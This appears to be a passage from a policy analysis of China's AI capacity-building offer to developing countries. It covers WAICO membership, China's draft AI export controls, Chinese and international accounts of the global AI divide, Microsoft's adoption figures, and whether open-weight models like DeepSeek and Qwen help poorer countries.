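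Critics can point to WAICO's membership. Stan, citing Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. With China that makes 29, none of them the United States, Canada, Britain or an EU member, and the eight countries that signed later in July didn't change this. The US absence was predictable, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI.

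Still, joining WAICO does not make a country a client of China. Vietnam and Brunei have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's, Indonesia disputes Chinese claims to waters off its coast, and Brazil has its own AI policy. Such governments can join for the training and ignore the rest. The absences matter because most of the leading closed models and the best chips come from American companies, and joining WAICO gives a country no say over them. Members can put pressure only on China, but that pressure could be useful, for instance in getting longer courses.

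### What recipients want

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further than most in Shanghai, praising China's leadership and predicting that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. His country already has a minister for AI, who signed the agreement. But governments' own strategies are better evidence of what they want than speeches at a host's conference, and those strategies emphasize ownership. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy calls for an Africa-centred approach and stresses development and technological sovereignty. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI between 2024 and 2028, and its plan rejects "digital colonialism". India is collecting data in more than 22 of its languages and supporting Sarvam AI, a domestic company that builds its own models.

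Some analysts in the Global South are more worried about foreign suppliers than about exclusion. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of the UN advisory body, told UN News in January 2024 that the biggest threat AI posed to Africa was colonisation, with large multinationals imposing their solutions on the continent and leaving no room for local ones. That objection applies to Huawei as much as to Microsoft. It also suggests judging China's programme by whether a recipient could keep its systems running, or switch suppliers, if the Chinese partner left, which is a stricter test than the number of people trained.

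Training alone wouldn't be enough for that. About a third of Africa's computer science graduates leave to work in rich countries, according to the Fudan paper. A course in Shanghai may only make a good engineer easier to hire abroad, unless a laboratory or company at home can use the new skills and pay for them.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the 23 include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even though the list is not yet final.

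China has objected to other countries' technology barriers since 2023, which leaves it open to a charge of hypocrisy, but the draft is milder than that charge implies. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under these terms, a Kenyan developer could keep using a paid Chinese chatbot or an open Alibaba model they had already downloaded.

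The ministry replies to critics that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. This is a reasonable, if limited, defence, since no government would promise to export everything. Chinese writers also word their objections in a way that leaves room for proper use of export controls. In her People's Daily article, published after the draft, Wan objected to the *abuse* (滥用) of such controls.

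However, the draft restricts the overseas deployment of listed models, which conflicts with capacity-building. Suppose a health ministry wants to run an advanced Chinese model in its own data centre, so that patient records stay in the country and local engineers learn how the system works. If the model is closed and on the list, the supplier would need permission from Beijing. The ministry could use the same model over the internet without that permission, but the Chinese company would then control the computing and the updates, and could shut off access. For the most capable closed models, the rules would therefore favour the form of access that leaves the user most dependent.

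Aid projects may also need licences, because China's general rules on technology exports cover transfers through economic and technical cooperation as well as sales. A cooperation centre that taught a listed technique, for example, could need one. The commerce ministry could avoid this by exempting capacity-building projects in the final version. If simplified licensing for open source still requires an official to approve new releases, the supply of free models will depend on Beijing's policy as well as the companies' choices. Neither licensing requirement would take away what developing countries already have, but both would affect how much they can rely on China's offer in future.

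The American alternative is more openly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The programme aims, among other things, to reduce reliance on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans and guarantees. Buyers get better chips than China can sell them, but they pay for the package and remain subject to American export rules. Some governments have avoided choosing between American and Chinese technology. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge data-centre campus with American companies and chips, while one of its universities has built a reasoning model, K2Think, on Alibaba's Qwen.

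## Explaining and measuring the divide: Chinese and international accounts

China's aid programme is based on assumptions about why countries fall behind in AI, but the official documents barely explain them. In April 2026, two research groups tried to provide an explanation, one at Zhejiang University and the other at Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, published both reports. Zhejiang Lab is one of the conference's founders, as are Alibaba and Tencent, which both release open-weight models. The conference therefore has a stake in open-source AI, which both reports recommend, though this doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

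### "Digital Divide 3.0"

The Zhejiang University team, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, treat unequal AI capability as the latest stage of an older problem. In "Digital Divide 1.0" some people could not connect to the internet, and in 2.0 some could connect but not use it well. Version 3.0 concerns who has the computing power, data, talent, organisation and rules to benefit from AI. The numbering is not new, since Lin and Jia had already tied their concept to third-generation digital-divide theory in 2024. Fang and colleagues add a breakdown into six dimensions:

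- readiness, meaning whether a country has the infrastructure, skills, industry and regulators to absorb AI at all
- returns to firms, since many companies try AI and few profit from it
- computing power
- data, because models trained mostly on English text work worse for other languages and places
- labour, with well-paid engineers in rich countries and low-paid data labelling and content moderation in poor ones
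- rules, which a few advanced economies write around their own concerns

The evidence for a divide is strongest for computing power. Fang and colleagues cite the World Bank's finding that high-income countries own most of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and they put Africa's share of data-centre capacity below 1%. The evidence on returns is weaker. Fang and colleagues report that more than 60% of large companies are piloting or running AI projects, against less than 40% of the smallest ones, and that fewer than 5% of generative AI projects bring substantial returns. These are comparisons between companies, not countries, and the same pattern could exist within the United States alone.

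Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University made a more specific argument about data, telling Yang that developing countries hold valuable local data but lack the computing power to process it, so the data goes abroad and the profits stay there. This is plausible, though nobody in the debate has estimated the profits. The rules dimension mostly concerns priorities. Fang and colleagues say rich countries care about the safety of frontier models, while poorer ones want better harvests, clinics and schools.

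They trace all six dimensions to an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics. They cite computing costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra to show that frontier models are expensive to train. Investors then back the few companies that can afford to train them, and those companies lock in customers by owning the models, the cloud and the applications. Governments restrict chip exports and form exclusive alliances to protect their lead.

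The phrase comes from economics, where a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, but not all three. "Three obstacles" would be a more accurate name here, because technology, capital and politics are not goals that a country must choose between, and by the team's own account they reinforce one another.

Fang and colleagues see a solution in DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models anyone can download. They argue that DeepSeek replaced brute computing power with better engineering, and that the world should treat such models as "intelligent public goods", which people can inspect, adapt and run themselves. They call this approach the most fundamental force for achieving global AI equity.

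### Zhejiang Lab and the feedback loop

Zhejiang Lab's explanation is simpler. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, it attributes the divide to the cost of computing power, the dominance of closed models and the concentration of talent in a few advanced economies. Fudan University's president, Jin Li, listed nearly the same scarce resources in an interview the university published in July.

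Both Zhejiang reports explain the divide with a feedback loop. A country with plenty of chips can train better models, which win customers and investment. That money pays for more chips and attracts engineers from elsewhere, who build the next model. A country without chips loses its engineers and has less to offer investors. The lab's abstract, in the World Internet Conference's *Evolution Trends, Multidimensional Impacts and Cooperative Governance Paths* (2026), warns that latecomers will go from gradually catching up to "systemic dependency".

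There is good evidence that chips, money and talent are now in few hands, but the loop is a claim about change over time. To support it, researchers would have to show that the leaders' advantage keeps growing. China's own record fits the theory poorly. Fang and colleagues report that private AI investment in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, about 12 times China's $9.3 billion, yet DeepSeek built models that competed with American ones. They present DeepSeek as the remedy but do not discuss it as a counterexample. The loop may still hold for small countries such as Laos, which lacks China's huge pool of engineers and companies rich enough to buy thousands of chips.

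Zhejiang Lab argues, more originally, that the divide is also ecological. In its account, the AI race uses enormous amounts of electricity and resources, and supply chains push the environmental costs onto developing countries, which get little of the profit. This could well be true of mining and some manufacturing, but it fits data centres badly. Fang and colleagues locate about 90% of them in North America, Europe and East Asia, so most of the electricity and cooling water they use comes from there too. The lab would need to measure the environmental damage at each stage of the chain to know who bears most of it.

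To remedy the divide, the lab proposes open innovation infrastructure, international public goods, open-source ecosystems, local capacity-building and stronger governance through the UN. It also rejects "one-way aid", a criticism that fairly applies to some of China's own short training courses.

### What the international accounts measure

Fang and colleagues use the IMF's AI Preparedness Index for their first dimension. The index scores economies from 0 to 1 by averaging indicators of digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF launched it in 2024 with 174 economies, although Fang and colleagues give the number as 142. On 2023 data, advanced economies averaged about 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index estimates how well a country could absorb AI, so a country could score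 well even if few people there use it. One year of scores also cannot show a trend.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, ranked 170 economies in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. Its index covers "frontier technologies" in general and combines internet infrastructure, skills, research, industrial capacity and access to finance. The report also says that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for about 40% of the world's corporate spending on research and development, which is a better indication than the index of who is likely to own AI.

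The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* examines countries' connectivity, computing power, local data and skills. High-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, had produced 87% of notable AI models. They also had 77% of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%. This last figure comes closest to the divide as Chinese policy describes it, because a country with no data centres can use AI but can do little to develop it.

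The World Bank's next major study, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), is a broad assessment of AI in developing economies rather than an index. The accompanying press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), reports its finding that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, and that the share in rich countries is over three times as high. Poor countries therefore have some protection for now, partly because fewer of their people work in offices, but this is hardly an advantage.

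The UN's scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, reviews evidence gathered by others. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel found that AI adoption in the Global South is far behind that in the North, and that there are large differences in computing infrastructure and models. In a passage quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, the panel wrote that "access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit", because countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may lose control over standards and safeguards. Zhejiang Lab's warning about dependency is much the same, without the prediction that it will become permanent.

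### Is the divide widening?

Whether the divide is widening depends on how it is measured, although nearly everyone in this debate says it is. Suppose AI use rises from 20% to 40% of people in rich countries and from 10% to 25% in poor ones. The gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. But people in rich countries were twice as likely to use AI before and are now only 1.6 times as likely, so by that measure the divide has narrowed. It has widened if we compare non-users instead, because their share of the population in poor countries rises from 1.125 to 1.25 times the share in rich countries.

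Microsoft publishes the most recent figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period, using data from its own software and adjusting for differences between countries in devices and internet access. Microsoft acknowledges that no single metric is perfect. This one is probably least reliable where people use phones and rarely use Windows computers. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and, for the second quarter of 2026, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

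| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the latest quarter the gap grew by half a point, while the ratio fell slightly, within rounding error. Both are higher than in the second half of 2025, though the ratio is only slightly higher. The ratio of non-users also rose, from about 1.14 to 1.18. The South is therefore not catching up in use by any of these measures, but "rapidly widening" fits only the gap in points.

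Microsoft's statement that adoption in the North grew "nearly twice as fast" in late 2025 has the same problem, because it compares percentage-point increases. The North started from a level about 1.75 times as high as the South's, so the proportional growth rates were nearly the same.

This evidence does not show whether the divide in the Chinese sense is widening. Microsoft counts both a student who asks a chatbot one question and an engineer who adapts a model for a hospital as users. No international body has a comparable quarterly series for the ability to build, modify or regulate AI. The snapshots of data centres and models show a far larger gap than the usage figures do, but not whether it is widening or narrowing.

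### Export controls or electricity?

Fang and colleagues blame much of the divide on export controls and monopoly, while the international studies emphasise more ordinary shortages. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in November 2025, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, namely electricity, connectivity and computing. It finds that the North–South gap widened sharply in countries with income per person below $20,000. The World Bank also points to skills and the quality of institutions.

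The ordinary shortages explain much more of the divide in AI use than export controls do. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chip sales to the United Arab Emirates in 2023, but the Emirates still led the world in early 2026, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI. Malawi was not a target of those rules, yet its rate of use is among the lowest. People can use a chatbot that runs on chips in another country, so a shortage of chips at home affects them less than a power cut does.

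Export controls matter more for building AI, because training large models requires advanced chips, which the United States can refuse to sell. The controls affect China above all, along with a few other countries that could afford large numbers of chips, but matter little to a low-income country without reliable electricity. Fang and colleagues acknowledge weak power grids and high borrowing costs, but their theory of three forces does not really account for either.

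The concern about monopoly is harder to dismiss, because the few companies that own the best models can raise prices, change terms or withdraw from a small market. A Chinese supplier of closed models could do the same, though Fang and colleagues name only American companies.

The Chinese and international accounts agree more on remedies than on diagnoses. The World Bank says developing countries don't need to build "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", but must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions. The Bank's later article *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends affordable "small AI" for specific tasks. Fang and colleagues likewise want models that local teams can adapt and run with little bandwidth, as well as regional centres that share computing time. The main difference is that the Chinese reports also call for developing countries to gain power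 over international rules.

### China's place in the figures

China looks like a laggard or a leader depending on the measure. The IMF's index gives it about 0.64, below the average for advanced economies but well above the emerging-market average. UNCTAD's index places it 21st of 170. Both indices reward broad development, so they understate the strength of China's best companies and laboratories. Private investment figures also understate China's strength, because they leave out state funding and what large companies spend on their own data centres.

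The World Bank divides countries by income and counts China as upper-middle-income, which puts it on the same side of the divide as Laos. But Microsoft's 2025 report puts 86% of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States and China combined. If the divide is drawn between these two AI powers and everyone else, China is on the side with most of the capacity.

China also has a large effect on the North–South usage figures. The world average of 18.8% in the second quarter is possible only if the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. China alone has nearly a fifth, so Microsoft must be counting it in the South. A surge of AI use in China would then narrow the North–South gap even if use in Africa stayed the same.

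Fang and colleagues present China as both a developing country and an AI power, much as the Initiative did. They cite China's low investment to show how far the United States is ahead, then offer a Chinese company as the solution for everyone else. In Global Times' *From digital to embodied intelligence* (2026), Gong Ke described China as a technology pioneer, an exporter of practical experience and a trusted partner. China can be a developing country and an AI power at once, since its income per person is still far below America's. But this combination makes "the Global South" a poor category for studying the divide. The ten or so largest middle-income countries have much more in common with China than with the poorest states, and a good measure would report China separately.

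### Do open-weight models narrow the divide?

DeepSeek's spread is the best evidence in favour. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated that in 2025 people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people elsewhere. It also found large market shares in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or absent. A free product clearly reached people whom the American companies had not. Still, most of them presumably used DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on the company's servers and so gives them access but no more control than a free American chatbot would. The overall North–South gap also grew over the same period, though it might have grown faster without DeepSeek.

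Running the model locally is much harder. DeepSeek-V3, which Fang and colleagues praise for its efficiency, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which greatly reduces the calculation. But the computer must keep all 671 billion in memory, because the next word may use different ones. Even at one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chips. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and needs steady power and cooling. A ministry could afford one but a district hospital could not, so the shared regional centres that Fang and colleagues propose would make sense.

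Smaller models avoid most of that cost. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model that is built on Alibaba's Qwen and can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. It could use Qwen because Alibaba had published the weights. AI Singapore also had funding and skilled engineers, in a country where over 60% of working-age people already use AI.

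Local adaptation could help most with language. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. It also credits better performance in Asian languages for part of the recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. But open models do not automatically work well in neglected languages. In IrokoBench, a 2024 test covering 17 African languages, Adelani and colleagues found that the best open model reached only 63% of the performance of the best closed one, GPT-4o. Both kinds of model have improved greatly since, so the exact figure is out of date. The underlying problem is a shortage of training text, which publishing a model's weights does not fix.

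Fang and colleagues concede that the main bottleneck for most developing countries is often the "organizational capacity to turn models into services" rather than the availability of models. If so, free models help most in countries that already have that capacity, such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil. They may bring those countries closer to the United States and China while leaving the poorest countries further behind all of them. Microsoft's usage figures would not show this, because they do not distinguish a service that local engineers built and can repair from a chatbot on a foreign server.
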